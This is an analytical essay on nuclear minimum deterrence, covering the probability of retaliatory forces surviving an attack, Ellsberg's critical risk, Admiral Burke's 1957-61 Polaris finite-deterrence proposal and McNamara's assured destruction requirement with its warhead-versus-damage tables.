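# Minimum Deterrence: How Much Surviving Retaliatory Force Is Enough

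## What makes a retaliatory force large enough

Minimum deterrence is the view that a state needs only enough nuclear weapons to deter others from attacking it, and that this number is small. Deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation, so only the weapons a state could still use after being attacked count toward it. According to *Revisiting ‘Minimal Nuclear Deterrence’* (Erästö 2022), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, all nuclear-armed states except Russia and the United States already follow this principle or something close to it. People who want the United States to adopt it disagree about the number, with proposals ranging from a few hundred warheads to 1,000.

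That spread exists because people disagree about how many weapons would get through after an attack and how much damage an opponent would refuse to risk. The first question is largely one of engineering and arithmetic, while the second depends on how a few foreign leaders think.

### Strikes, targets and purposes

A first strike is a nuclear attack that opens the exchange, usually meant to destroy the other side's weapons on the ground. A second strike is retaliation with whatever survives. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, used this distinction in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) to argue that a state must be able to strike back after an attack in order to deter one, and that matching the enemy's bombers and missiles one for one does not give it that ability. Many commentators at the time assumed that two nuclear powers would deter each other automatically.

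Planners also sort attacks by target. Counterforce attacks go after the opponent's nuclear weapons and the command system that controls them. Countervalue attacks go after what the opponent values, mainly cities and industry. Erästö finds that writers disagree about conventional forces, which some count as countervalue targets and others as counterforce targets. Minimum deterrence tends to favour countervalue targeting, because missile silos are hard to destroy and a state with a handful of surviving weapons cannot spare several for each silo.

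Deterrence by punishment discourages an opponent from attacking by threatening to make it suffer in return, while deterrence by denial persuades the opponent that the attack will fail. Damage limitation aims to reduce the harm a state would suffer if war came anyway, by destroying enemy weapons before launch or stopping them on the way. Glaser and Fetter (2016) asked whether the United States should seek such a capability against China. They put the threshold for meaningful damage limitation between ten medium-yield warheads on ten cities and 40 equivalent megatons, a unit that adjusts a weapon's yield for the area it can destroy. Forty equivalent megatons would kill about a fifth of the American population. They think far less is enough for deterrence. They quote McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, who wrote in 1969 that real political leaders would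 regard a decision that brought even "one hydrogen bomb on one city" of their own country as a catastrophic blunder.

Officials have confused reducing the damage from a war with taking away the enemy's deterrent. Clark Clifford, Johnson's last secretary of defense, told the president that if the United States could cut its own expected deaths from 120 million to somewhere between 10 and 40 million, the Soviets would lose their deterrent. Glaser and Fetter ask what an American president would do at the risk of 10 to 40 million deaths that he would not do at the risk of 120 million. The lower toll would be a much better outcome if war came, but it would not give him a reason to start one.

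### The attacker's sum

The logic of punishment fits on one line. Glaser (2011), in *Deterrence of Cyber Attacks and U.S. National Security*, breaks an attacker's decision into four parts: the benefit it wants, the chance of getting it, the cost the defender would impose, and the chance that the defender really would impose it. Multiply the first pair to get the expected gain, G. Call the cost D, for damage, and the chance of retaliation p. Then the threat deters when

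p × D > G

The attacker makes all of these estimates according to its own values, so even a retaliatory force that works perfectly will not deter an attacker who believes the force is broken.

Dividing by p shows how much damage the defender must threaten when retaliation is uncertain. If retaliation is certain, the damage has only to exceed the attacker's gain. At a 50 per cent chance it must exceed twice the gain, and at 5 per cent, twenty times. That ratio would be hopeless for conventional weapons but may not be for nuclear ones, since few prizes are worth even a twentieth of a capital city. Denis Healey, a British defence secretary of the 1960s, used to say that 5 per cent credibility of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, while it took 95 per cent to reassure the Europeans. By the inequality, the first half of his remark implies that the Soviet Union stood to lose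 more than twenty times what it could gain. The second half concerns extended deterrence, the use of one's own retaliatory threat to protect allies, who have to make a different calculation.

The probability p depends on both ability and will. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs in the 1970s and 1980s, and Boyd (2016) reports in *Revealed Preference and the Minimum Requirements of Nuclear Deterrence* that some of its leaders doubted whether the bombs could credibly deter a Soviet-backed invasion. A superpower knows that a weak state would risk a much worse attack in return if it used a bomb, so it may not believe the threat. A threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack is more believable because the victim would have less left to protect. Most calculations of minimum deterrence deal with that case and assume the will to retaliate.

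There is a catch in the inequality as it stands. It measures attack against a peaceful alternative worth zero. Daniel Ellsberg, then also at RAND, pointed out that the real alternative is waiting, and waiting carries a risk of its own, since the other side may strike first. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, therefore compared the payoffs of peace, of striking first and of being struck first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader values peace at 0, being struck first at −100 and striking first at −20, because the opponent's weapons are vulnerable and little would come back. Peace beats striking. But if the leader puts the chance of an enemy attack above 20 per cent, waiting has an expected value below −20 and striking first looks better. Ellsberg called this tipping point the critical risk:

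critical risk = (peace − striking first) / (peace − being struck first)

If the opponent puts its weapons where an attack cannot find them, so that striking first is worth −80, the critical risk rises to 80 per cent. A radar glitch or a bad week of diplomacy is then much less likely to convince anyone that the risk is that high.

The same reasoning shows how extra weapons can make deterrence worse. Ellsberg's example was a plan to base unprotected, slow-firing American missiles at fixed sites in Europe. A well-planned Soviet attack would have destroyed most of them, so they would have added little to retaliation. But they would have added a good deal to an American first strike. That would have made being struck first look worse to Moscow, lowered the Soviet critical risk, and probably made deterrence less reliable.

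### Owned, surviving, delivered

How large are p and D for a particular force? Everything depends on keeping three numbers apart: the weapons a state owns, the weapons that survive an attack, and the weapons that reach their targets. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles between the first number and the last. A force must

- operate safely and affordably in peacetime;
- survive the attack;
- receive a decision to retaliate;
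- reach enemy territory;
- get past fighters and missiles;
- destroy targets that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated.

Losses at each stage compound, so a large force can shrink to a small one even if no single loss is shocking. If 60 of 100 missiles are ready on the day, half of those survive, orders reach 90 per cent of the survivors, 80 per cent of those that receive orders fly properly and 70 per cent of the remainder penetrate the defences, about fifteen arrive. Low peacetime readiness alone can greatly reduce the force. Congressional testimony from 1956 put the flying time of America's strategic bombers at 31 hours a month, or about 4 per cent of the time, and that figure included aircraft without bombs. Wohlstetter noted a widespread impression that a third of the bombers were in the air and ready at all times.

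Wohlstetter's main target was a remark by the journalist Richard Rovere that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would make aggression a folly even for an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Rovere had assumed that the ten bombs would arrive. Wohlstetter calculated that if the enemy aimed its huge force at those bombers, one of them would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving, even if they were dispersed to ten sites and heavily sheltered. The example is extreme, but it shows that we can tell little from an arsenal's size without specifying the attack it must survive. Erästö cites a theoretical minimum of two weapons, one that the adversary might destroy and one that it knows it cannot, and the difficulty lies in securing the second.

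### The survival formula

Suppose a state has n weapons and each survives an attack with probability s, independently of the others. The chance that at least k survive is

P(at least k) = Σ C(n, i) × sⁱ × (1 − s)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i weapons out of n. Each term is the probability of exactly i survivors. If a single survivor is enough, the sum collapses to 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, one minus the chance of losing everything.

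Glaser and Fetter's estimates for China's roughly 20 silo-based missiles show what the bottom of the range looks like. Assuming that the United States had found every silo, they gave a 55 to 95 per cent chance that none would survive an American first strike, at least a 90 per cent chance that no more than one would, and near certainty that no more than two would. Worked backwards through the formula, a 55 per cent chance of total loss means that each missile had about a 3 per cent chance of surviving. Twenty such missiles still leave the attacker a 45 per cent chance of facing at least one. At the other end of the estimate the chance is 5 per cent, and a threat resting on those silos alone would need damage worth twenty times the gain. (China had mobile missiles as well, which the calculation leaves out.)

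The assumption that missiles survive independently is questionable, and it greatly affects the estimated chance of losing the whole force. If sixteen missiles sit at separate sites and each survives independently with probability 0.5, eight survive on average, and the chance that none survives is 0.5^16, or about 1 in 65,000. If all sixteen are on a single submarine that survives with probability 0.5, the average is still eight, but the chance that none survives is 1 in 2.

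| Missiles that must survive | Sixteen separate missiles | One submarine carrying sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 99.998% | 50% |
| At least 4 | 98.9% | 50% |
| At least 8 | 59.8% | 50% |
| At least 12 | 3.8% | 50% |
| All 16 | 0.0015% | 50% |

Which force is better depends on how much damage the opponent would refuse to risk. Successive missiles do not add equal damage, since the first bomb on a capital is devastating and the sixteenth may fall on ruins. If they did, an attacker who went by averages would fear the two forces equally. The separate missiles are the better threat against an opponent who would be deterred by the loss of one city, because they make retaliation nearly certain, while the submarine gives only an even chance of it. The submarine is better if the opponent would accept losing fewer than twelve cities.

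Losing the submarine is an example of common failure, in which a single cause removes many or all retaliatory units at once. Separate missiles can also fail together. If the attacker has a 10 per cent chance of cutting the only communications link that carries launch orders, the chance of no retaliation is at least 10 per cent, whether the state has sixteen missiles or sixteen hundred. Adding weapons helps against independent losses, but the remedy for a shared weakness is a second link or a second kind of weapon.

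### Four routes to assured retaliation

Some states want more than a good chance of retaliating. In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu Riqiang (2013), a Chinese scholar of nuclear strategy, defines assured retaliation to mean that some weapons would survive and be used even in the worst case, a surprise attack with no early warning against forces at their everyday level of alert. Wu names four ways to achieve it.

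A state can build so many weapons that losing any one of them hardly matters. This brute-force use of the survival formula invites an arms race. Wohlstetter observed that spreading a force over more bases is worthwhile only up to a point, because adding a warhead costs the enemy much less than adding a base costs the defender.

A state can keep at least one very quiet missile submarine at sea at all times. Erästö writes that most analysts consider concealment under water the best method. This concealment depends entirely on the submarine being quiet. A state with one boat on patrol has accepted the situation in the right-hand column of the table, but it hopes the boat's probability of survival is far above one half.

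A state can keep silo-based missiles on alert and launch them on warning, before the incoming warheads land. Wu calls this dangerous because of false alarms. Launch on warning also fits his own definition badly, since that definition assumes the state gets no warning.

A state can instead keep its land-based missiles moving constantly and at random, but Wu thinks this is very hard to do in practice. States usually keep mobile missiles in garrisons and send them out only in a crisis or for training, so a surprise attack could catch them there. A Chinese DF-21 missile unit also needed six vehicles and could fire only from sites that surveyors had prepared beforehand. Wohlstetter foresaw political difficulty, too, in sending nuclear convoys along the public roads of allied countries.

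A state that takes none of these routes cannot be sure it could retaliate. It must hope that first-strike uncertainty, the attacker's doubt that it can destroy every weapon in time, is enough to deter an attack.

### The owner's threshold and the opponent's

The sufficiency threshold is the smallest expected retaliation that stops a given opponent from attacking, so it depends on the opponent. The state that owns the force has its own threshold for trusting it, which may be different. Wu dates American and Soviet belief in some Chinese retaliatory capability to the mid-1970s, after China deployed a new intermediate-range missile. Chinese leaders gained confidence only in the mid-1980s, when their missile troops could launch independently. Foreign governments could not see such weaknesses and probably assumed that deployed missiles worked.

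Planners must set a figure for unacceptable damage, the loss they think an opponent would not risk for any available gain. They often base it on something other than evidence about the opponent. In the 1960s, Washington required the ability to destroy 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Glaser and Fetter point out that this requirement largely reflected the level beyond which additional warheads added little destruction.

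Bundy's threshold of one city is also a guess, though a more plausible one. Boyd leans towards it but reports an objection from the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who argue that wars begin when at least one country takes a tremendous gamble, and that some of those gambles have been worse than the prospect of losing a city. Their evidence includes the outbreak of both world wars. Boyd replies that critics of the one-city threshold have to reach back seven decades for examples. That is fair, and nobody in 1914 expected to lose a capital in an afternoon, but neither point shows that the threat of losing one city would deter every leader in every crisis.

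Ellsberg's scheme allowed for this doubt. Its Soviet payoffs were American estimates, and he gave three reasons why deterrence might fail even when the calculation favoured waiting over striking: the estimates could be wrong, the payoffs could change, and Soviet behaviour might be impulsive or unauthorised. He therefore recommended a wide margin between the value of waiting and the value of striking. A state that follows this advice will aim well above its best guess of the opponent's threshold, but it has to decide for itself how far above.

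## The US Navy's proposal for a small submarine force, 1957 to 1961

Between 1957 and 1961 senior US Navy officers, led by Admiral Arleigh Burke, the Chief of Naval Operations, argued that a modest fleet of missile submarines could be the main American deterrent. They called this finite deterrence, a term that a naval commander, Paul Backus, coined in a prize-winning 1959 essay. *How Much is Enough?* (Burr 2009), a collection of declassified papers, shows that Burke thought about 40 submarines with 16 missiles each would be a reasonable force. The missile was Polaris, which a submarine could fire from under water and which Britain later bought for its own submarines.

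Burke's rival was the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and missiles. SAC planned a counterforce attack with high-yield weapons on every Soviet airfield and nuclear installation it could find.

### From six submarines to 45

The Navy's first plan was much smaller. *Introduction of the Fleet Ballistic Missile into Service* (1957), by Burke's analysts at the Naval Warfare Analysis Group, recommended six submarines by 1965, enough to keep two or three in firing position against Moscow and a few other heavily defended targets. It recommended more only if extra funding became available, so that the submarines would not take money from the Navy's other work. It described the question of how much damage the United States had to threaten as "more political and psychological than military" and did not try to answer it.

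The planners' own appendix shows that the force needed for one city could differ twentyfold, depending on which loss they thought would deter Soviet leaders. It assumed one-megaton missiles, half of which would land within four miles of the aim point. About 20 of these missiles would be needed to destroy half of Moscow's industrial capital, but one would be enough to kill half of the city's people if the planners counted fallout and the city had no shelters.

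In December 1957 Rear Admiral Roy Johnson, who ran the Navy's long-range planning group, circulated the Office of the Chief of Naval Operations' paper *Adaptation of the National Military Posture to the era of Nuclear Parity*. Johnson's planners based deterrence on the assured delivery of rather few weapons. They estimated that ten delivered weapons would cause a quarter as many casualties as the first hundred, so each of the first ten would cause, on average, three times as many as each of the next ninety. They concluded that Strategic Air Command should accept being able to deliver a smaller attack in exchange for a force that was safer from surprise attack. They thought that a force certain to deliver a tenth of SAC's existing capability, or even a hundredth, would be better than the vulnerable one it had.

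Johnson's planners also proposed a ceiling on city casualties, because they thought killing much more than 30 per cent of a city's population was militarily wasteful. Once SAC could expect to reach that level in the chosen cities, they argued, it should aim its remaining weapons at military and industrial targets. They accepted that a nuclear stalemate would not deter smaller wars, and they asked for larger conventional forces, including improved aircraft carriers. The Navy had an interest in that conclusion, and the Air Force had an interest in the opposite one.

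By 1959 the planned fleet had grown to 45. That August Maurice Stans, President Eisenhower's budget director, told the National Security Council about a briefing he had received on Polaris. It had said that with 45 submarines, 29 of them deployed at all times, the Navy could destroy 232 targets, which was "sufficient to destroy all of Russia". Twenty-nine submarines carry 464 missiles, exactly two for each target, so the planners were probably allowing a second missile for failures and misses. The arithmetic doesn't show whether they worked out the fleet from a list of targets, as Burr implies, or the number of targets from the fleet.

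Stans asked why, if Polaris could do this, the country also needed other missiles, SAC's aircraft and overseas bases. He was told that this was "someone else's problem". Burke never fully answered the question either. He assumed that the United States would keep some bombers and land-based missiles but, as Blanton and Burr (2010) point out, he never proposed how many, so only the submarine part of his finite force had a definite size.

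In July 1961 Burke asked a Senate subcommittee for 45 submarines with 720 missiles. About 400 of the missiles would be on station at any time, forty times the number that Johnson's planners had said would produce a major disaster. Burke had little evidence about what would deter Soviet leaders. In 1960 he told his admirals that these leaders had worked too hard to industrialise Russia to risk its devastation.

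### Why a hidden force could be finite

Burke's argument began with the difficulty of finding a submarine. In 1957 the Naval Warfare Analysis Group tested this under an assumption unfavourable to the submarine, that it had to surface for ten minutes before firing. A missile with a range of 1,150 miles could reach Moscow from about a million square miles of sea. To stop a launch anywhere in that area, the Soviet Union would have to keep about 175 teams of search and attack aircraft on station, which would require 2,300 aircraft in all. Firing from under water would make the search even harder, and Burke expected longer-range missiles to widen the launch area to tens of millions of square miles.

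A force that the enemy cannot find does not have to fire quickly. In the Office of the Chief of Naval Operations' *Views on Adequacy of U.S. Deterrent/Retaliatory Forces* (1959), Burke described the dilemma of relying on missiles at known sites. If American leaders saw uncertain signs of a Soviet missile launch, they could lose those missiles by waiting, or start a devastating war by firing on a false alarm. Submarines at sea would spare them the choice, because the missiles would still be there after the facts were clear. Burke also thought the extra time would let a president retaliate by degrees and use the threat of further strikes to bargain.

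A crisis then becomes less dangerous for both sides. Soviet leaders gain little by attacking first, because the United States will still retaliate from its submarines, and they have less reason to fear a hasty American attack. In Ellsberg's terms, the hidden fleet raises the Soviet critical risk. Johnson's planners hoped Moscow would also build hidden forces and scrap its vulnerable ones. They called the result a stable stalemate of mutual deterrence.

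Concealment allowed the fleet to stay small without fear of losing it to a surprise attack, but the limit on its size came from the choice of targets. Even a perfectly hidden fleet would have to grow if its job was to destroy Soviet missile sites, since each new site, real or dummy, would require more warheads. Burke saw no theoretical limit to the number of such targets. He therefore chose ones that the Soviet Union could not readily multiply: the government and Communist Party control apparatus, and the main industrial centres. Until both sides had many hidden missiles, he would also have targeted the bases of bombers able to reach North America.

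Burke admitted that attacking these targets would kill a lot of people, but insisted that killing them was not the objective. He argued that counterforce would kill many more. To destroy protected military sites, SAC would burst large weapons on the ground, which spreads fallout widely. Smaller weapons burst in the air were enough to destroy factories and government buildings.

### The case for more

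The Air Force thought that the Navy had given up on winning. Lieutenant General David Burchinal, its deputy director of plans, told the Air War College in January 1961 that finite deterrence was only "part of a strategy". He said that a force fit only for retaliating against cities openly invited the Soviet Union to attack American allies or to expand at the edges of its sphere. He also believed that Soviet leaders would find losing their military power the hardest loss to accept.

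Burchinal had found the weakest point in Burke's case, the claim that Moscow knew an attack on the NATO allies would bring the same retaliation as an attack on the United States. That threat was harder to believe once Soviet missiles could destroy American cities in return. But the Air Force's strategy had the same problem unless its counterforce attack could destroy nearly all of those missiles.

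The most probing criticism came from the RAND Corporation, which did much of its work for the Air Force. *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (Wohlstetter and Rowen, 1959) began by estimating that advocates of minimum deterrence were in effect relying on about ten million Soviet deaths. One Navy study had set the standard at a quarter of the people in the 50 largest cities, or roughly seven million. Backus's list of about two hundred targets came to fewer than 12 million. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered.

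Wohlstetter and Rowen argued that a leader in a crisis compares one disaster with another, so Soviet leaders might risk ten million deaths without taking them lightly. They might expect ten million dead if they struck first and perhaps 150 million if the Americans did. With those figures, Ellsberg's formula gives a critical risk of 10/150, or about 7 per cent, if only deaths count and peace brings none. A Soviet leader who thought an American attack more likely than that would do better to strike. If retaliation would kill 50 million, the critical risk rises to a third. A government losing a war on its borders or facing revolt in Eastern Europe might also expect harm from staying at peace. Wohlstetter and Rowen therefore wanted retaliation to be nearly certain to kill many times ten million people and set the Soviet economy back by at least a generation.

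This objection is powerful against a low threshold but weaker against Burke's fleet, which could have delivered far more than ten weapons if most of it survived and received its orders. Wohlstetter and Rowen doubted both conditions. They called Polaris extremely promising but warned that an enemy could concentrate on a few submarines, perhaps locating each one when it fired its first missile. They added that missiles arriving singly might be easy to intercept and that people could leave the cities.

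Wohlstetter and Rowen worried more about command. The president and the senior commanders could not live under water, and keeping them in the air would have taken about ten substitutes for each post. Communications were also vulnerable. In February 1959 five transatlantic cables were cut, presumably by the crew of a Soviet trawler. A failure of command could disable the whole fleet at once, so Wohlstetter and Rowen wanted more money for protected command posts and communications.

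They also considered what would happen if deterrence failed. In their example, the Soviet Union miscalculated and started a war in 1963. Without counterforce attacks or effective defences, 160 million Americans might die. Better protection for SAC, a modest counterforce capability and sheltered air defences might cut the toll to 60 million, and fallout shelters might halve that number. They answered readers who saw no difference between 60 million and 160 million deaths by pointing out that 100 million more people would survive.

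Burke had no good answer to this. But the saving depended on a poorly coordinated Soviet attack, and Wohlstetter and Rowen said they could not promise it. They also conceded that preparing to limit the damage made war somewhat more likely, because it gave Moscow reason to fear an American first strike. They judged the added danger tolerable because the United States could expect a catastrophe even if it struck first.

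In December 1960 the Pentagon's Weapons Systems Evaluation Group finished a study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, WSEG-50, that was less hopeful about counterforce. Colonel Benjamin Chapla sent its summary to the White House in *Memorandum from Col. Chapla to Bundy, March 31* (1961). The analysts assumed that the United States would strike first and could destroy 90 per cent of the Soviet Union's fixed missile sites. Without shelters or missile defences, more than three quarters of Americans would still die, unless the Soviet Union had neglected to build mobile missiles or missiles it could launch on warning. The analysts concluded that each side could keep a retaliatory force that the other could not neutralise without a major technological breakthrough.

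This supported Burke on counterforce. The analysts also thought his submarines would be relatively invulnerable, provided that the Navy made them quieter and Soviet methods of hunting them did not greatly improve, but they did not endorse an all-submarine force. Mobile weapons such as Polaris looked better the more missiles the Soviet Union had, while the Air Force's silo-based Minuteman looked better the more missiles the United States wanted to have left after an attack. The choice of weapon therefore depended partly on the disputed question of how much retaliation was enough.

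According to Burr, WSEG-50 also found that minimum deterrence did not pose a credible enough threat. The summary shows that the analysts were worried because, in a stalemate, the NATO allies could no longer count on American retaliation against the most likely kinds of Soviet aggression. More warheads would not have solved that problem if both sides could always retaliate. The analysts recommended stronger forces for local wars, much as Johnson's planners had.

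### Why the proposal lost

Turning Burke down was strategically defensible. Eisenhower disliked excessive forces, but he did not know how many missiles the Soviet Union would build or how vulnerable American weapons would be, so he backed both Polaris and a large Minuteman force. Polaris was also new, and its first submarine did not go on patrol until the end of 1960. Burke himself wanted several kinds of retaliatory weapon in case the enemy found a way to defeat one. That is a sound argument for variety, but it does not require large numbers of each kind.

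In January 1961, a briefing on WSEG-50 impressed Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's secretary of defense, but a RAND briefing on counterforce a few days later impressed him more. That September he told Kennedy that a minimum force could neither strike the Soviet weapons held back for later attacks nor adequately deter aggression against allies. Burr thinks McNamara was partly attacking a straw man.

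A limit on the size of the nuclear force was already hard to defend politically. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many Americans feared a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour. Kennedy and other leading Democrats accused Eisenhower of allowing it, and the charge helped Kennedy win the presidency. He supported Polaris but had no interest in restraining SAC. The gap did not alarm Burke, who thought American forces could deter the Soviet Union even if it had more missiles, but few politicians wanted to campaign on that argument.

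The Navy also lost control of the target list. In 1960 Burke kept his submarines out of a single strategic command that SAC wanted to run. But that August Eisenhower agreed to put SAC's commander in charge of a new joint staff that would write the national plan for nuclear war. Eisenhower and his defense secretary, Thomas Gates, thought that the services coordinated their targets badly and that the Joint Chiefs could not produce a detailed plan. Burke expected the naval officers on the new staff to have no influence. Gates told him that the target list would be small, but Burke correctly predicted a big one. The first plan aimed more than 3,200 weapons at over a thousand targets. A fleet designed to hit 232 targets could not meet that requirement, even if every submarine survived.

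By early 1961 Burke's colleagues were cautious. Rear Admiral George Miller proposed moving American nuclear forces out of the country to mobile bases at sea. Senior admirals agreed with much of his reasoning but feared the proposal would look parochial, and one thought the Air Force was too entrenched to allow such a shift in funding. Burke retired that summer. McNamara later supported 41 Polaris submarines, almost exactly the fleet Burke had wanted, along with an eventual 1,000 Minuteman missiles. By 1964, though, he too was measuring deterrence against a fixed amount of destruction.

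## McNamara's assured destruction requirement

McNamara called his standard assured destruction. At first it required the ability to kill 25 to 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy two-thirds of Soviet industry, even after a surprise attack on American forces. Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst, gives these figures in Arms Control Wonk's *Assured Destruction* (2011). McNamara later lowered the standard to 20 to 25 per cent of the population and half of industry.

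McNamara explained the first standard to President Johnson in December 1964, in the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*. He put the human loss at 55 million people, about a quarter of the Soviet population. He admitted that nobody could say precisely how much destruction would deter an attack, but he thought it reasonable to assume that losses on this scale would destroy the Soviet Union as a national society. He argued that no industrialised nation could tolerate that, so the threat should deter an attack. His argument was about industrialised nations in general, and he offered no evidence about what Soviet leaders feared.

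### How the planners arrived at 400 warheads

The planners used tables showing how much a given number of warheads would destroy. Alain Enthoven, who ran the Pentagon's systems analysis office, and his colleague K. Wayne Smith published one of these tables in their 1971 book *How Much Is Enough?* The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* gives its first two entries. A hundred one-megaton warheads, or their equivalent, would kill 37 million people (15 per cent of the population) and destroy 59 per cent of industry. Two hundred would kill 21 per cent of the population and destroy 72 per cent of industry.

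McNamara's 1964 memorandum has an earlier table, with somewhat lower estimates, that continues to 1,600 warheads. The last two columns below show how many percentage points each extra hundred warheads would add.

| Estimate | Warheads delivered | Population killed | Industry destroyed | Deaths added per extra 100 | Industry added per extra 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthoven and Smith | 100 | 15% | 59% | 15 | 59 |
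| Enthoven and Smith | 200 | 21% | 72% | 6 | 13 |
| McNamara, 1964 | 100 | 11% | 50% | 11 | 50 |
| McNamara, 1964 | 200 | 19% | 65% | 8 | 15 |
| McNamara, 1964 | 400 | 28% | 74% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| McNamara, 1964 | 800 | 39% | 77% | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| McNamara, 1964 | 1,200 | 45% | 79% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| McNamara, 1964 | 1,600 | 49% | 80% | 1 | 0.25 |

Each additional warhead does less damage because the biggest cities are targeted first. The hundred largest Soviet cities held 24 per cent of the projected population and 64 per cent of industry, but beyond about 850 warheads the planners were aiming at towns of fewer than 20,000 people. McNamara identified 400 warheads as the point where returns began to diminish rapidly. That is true for industry, where each hundred warheads after that adds less than one percentage point to the share destroyed. The number of additional deaths declines more gradually,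 and a planner who considered only deaths could have defended 200 or 800 warheads almost as well.

Four hundred warheads were also more than needed to meet the requirement. Interpolating from the 1964 table, about 240 warheads would destroy two-thirds of industry and about 280 would kill 55 million people. The surplus helped guard against Soviet civil defense. If the Soviet Union built fallout shelters for everyone, 400 warheads would kill 51 million people instead of 68 million, which is still close to the target. By Enthoven and Smith's figures, 200 warheads were enough to meet the lower end of the later standard.

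In the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), McNamara defined the cost of assured destruction as the cost of being able to deliver the equivalent of 400 one-megaton warheads to Soviet cities. He estimated this cost at $16.8 billion over ten years, or $28.5 billion if the Soviet Union greatly enlarged its missile force and defended 25 urban areas. Four hundred was also about the number of missiles Burke had wanted to keep on station.

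The percentages probably came from the same tables. To compare weapons in 1964, McNamara's staff drew up a list of about 150 Soviet cities that together held a quarter of the population and two-thirds of industry, almost exactly the proportions in the first standard. The memorandum doesn't show whether the list or the percentages came first, but the match suggests that the standard described what a convenient number of warheads could destroy.

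The lower industrial figure may partly reflect a change in measurement. In 1965 the planners stopped giving extra weight to war industries, which were concentrated in a few places, and counted only gross industrial output. By that measure, the same attack destroyed a smaller percentage of industry. Enthoven and Smith acknowledged that the later standard, which set how much destruction was worth buying, was a "judgment reached by the Secretary of Defense" and accepted by the president, Congress and apparently the public.

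### What the estimates left out

The 1964 table included fallout, which is why shelters reduced deaths so much. Fire seems to have had little part in the Pentagon's calculations. The Department of Defense's *Damage Limiting* (1964) counted blast and fallout but left out high-altitude explosions designed to increase heat damage, because analysts had less confidence in their effects.

The estimates also left out deaths from hunger and epidemics. McNamara inferred social collapse from the percentages of population and industry destroyed. Nobody worked out whether a government could still feed people, move goods or keep order after losing two-thirds of its industry.

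These omissions all made the attack look less deadly than it would have been. That was sensible for planners who wanted to be sure of reaching a minimum, but it also means fewer than 400 warheads might have caused the losses they had in mind.

### A thousand Minuteman missiles

McNamara used the assured destruction requirement to refuse new weapons. He told Johnson that once the United States had the required capability, it should add offensive forces only if they would reduce the damage it suffered in a war. He calculated that the missiles already authorised could still kill 105 million people after a Soviet first strike, nearly twice the requirement. Adding about 600 bomber-delivered weapons would kill another 10 to 15 million and destroy only one or two per cent more of Soviet industry. The Air Force wanted a new bomber that would cost between $8.9 billion and $11.5 billion, and McNamara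 saw little reason to buy it. In 1965 the services proposed spending $50.5 billion on strategic forces over five years, and he recommended $27.3 billion.

The requirement did not justify 1,000 Minuteman missiles, however. McNamara's staff estimated that 540 Minuteman missiles alone could cover the 150 cities, as could 640 Polaris missiles alone. If the Soviet Union defended 15 cities and aimed 300 missiles at the Minuteman force, the number needed would rise to 950, but only on the assumption that Polaris submarines and bombers contributed nothing.

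A skeptical official had already noticed the problem. In August 1963 the Pentagon wanted 1,200 Minuteman missiles by 1969 and used assured destruction to justify them. An internal comment on that plan, published by the Office of the Historian, shows how little the justification depended on the number. Under expected conditions, American forces would kill 47 per cent of the Soviet population with no Minuteman missiles at all, 68 per cent with 950 and 71 per cent with 1,200. (These estimates are much higher than those of 1964.)

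The case for 1,200 missiles therefore rested on pessimistic conditions, in which 950 would kill 25 per cent of the Soviet population and 1,200 would kill 30 per cent. These conditions required six things to go wrong together, including effective Soviet defences, a larger Soviet missile force and unreliable American missiles. The official pointed out that if each had an even chance, the chance of all six was (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. The real chance could have been higher, since a Soviet government that invested heavily in defences might well build more and better missiles too. But the country still had to decide how much to pay for the ability to kill another 5 per cent of the Soviet population in an unlikely case.

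The official also compared three years of Pentagon plans:

| Year of plan | Main justification | American missiles planned | Soviet targets listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Counterforce | 1,987 | 1,775 |
| 1962 | Damage limitation | 2,163 | 1,510 |
| 1963 | Assured destruction | 1,972 | 1,540 |

The justification changed every year while the force stayed about the same size. The official suggested that McNamara might have chosen these numbers because he thought they were the lowest the services would accept. The official expected Enthoven to respond to the criticism by changing the rationale and keeping the figures.

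Even this critic did not push hard for a cut. Stopping at 950 would save about $1 billion over five years but only $50 million in the first, and it would give supporters of Barry Goldwater, a hawkish Republican senator, something to attack. McNamara eventually went below 1,200. The last 200 missiles were still one of the main issues in his December 1964 memorandum, but by November 1965 he was treating 1,000 as the approved level.

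Krepon quotes McGeorge Bundy, who later explained that 1,000 missiles was "a number that Congress would find acceptably large" and that McNamara could not have shown it to be strategically necessary. Some critics thought fewer would be enough, but the alternatives with political support came from the Air Force and ranged from 2,400 to 10,000 missiles. On this account, the assured destruction requirement gave McNamara a stronger case against 10,000 missiles than for 1,000.

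### The damage-limiting studies of 1964

Under McNamara's rule, the only way to justify more weapons was to show that they would save American lives. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, asked Glenn Kent, an Air Force brigadier general, to find out what all the possible programmes could achieve. The work took most of a year, according to Kent's *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008). After a first study in January 1964, the Pentagon asked the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and the Office of Civil Defense to analyse their own contributions. Brown's office combined the results that September in *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (Department of Defense, 1964).

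The analysts compared six kinds of protection: civil defence, missile defence, two kinds of bomber defence, submarine hunting and counterforce attacks. For each, they estimated what it would cost to offset another thousand pounds of Soviet missile payload. They then divided a given budget so that the last dollar spent on each added the same amount of protection.

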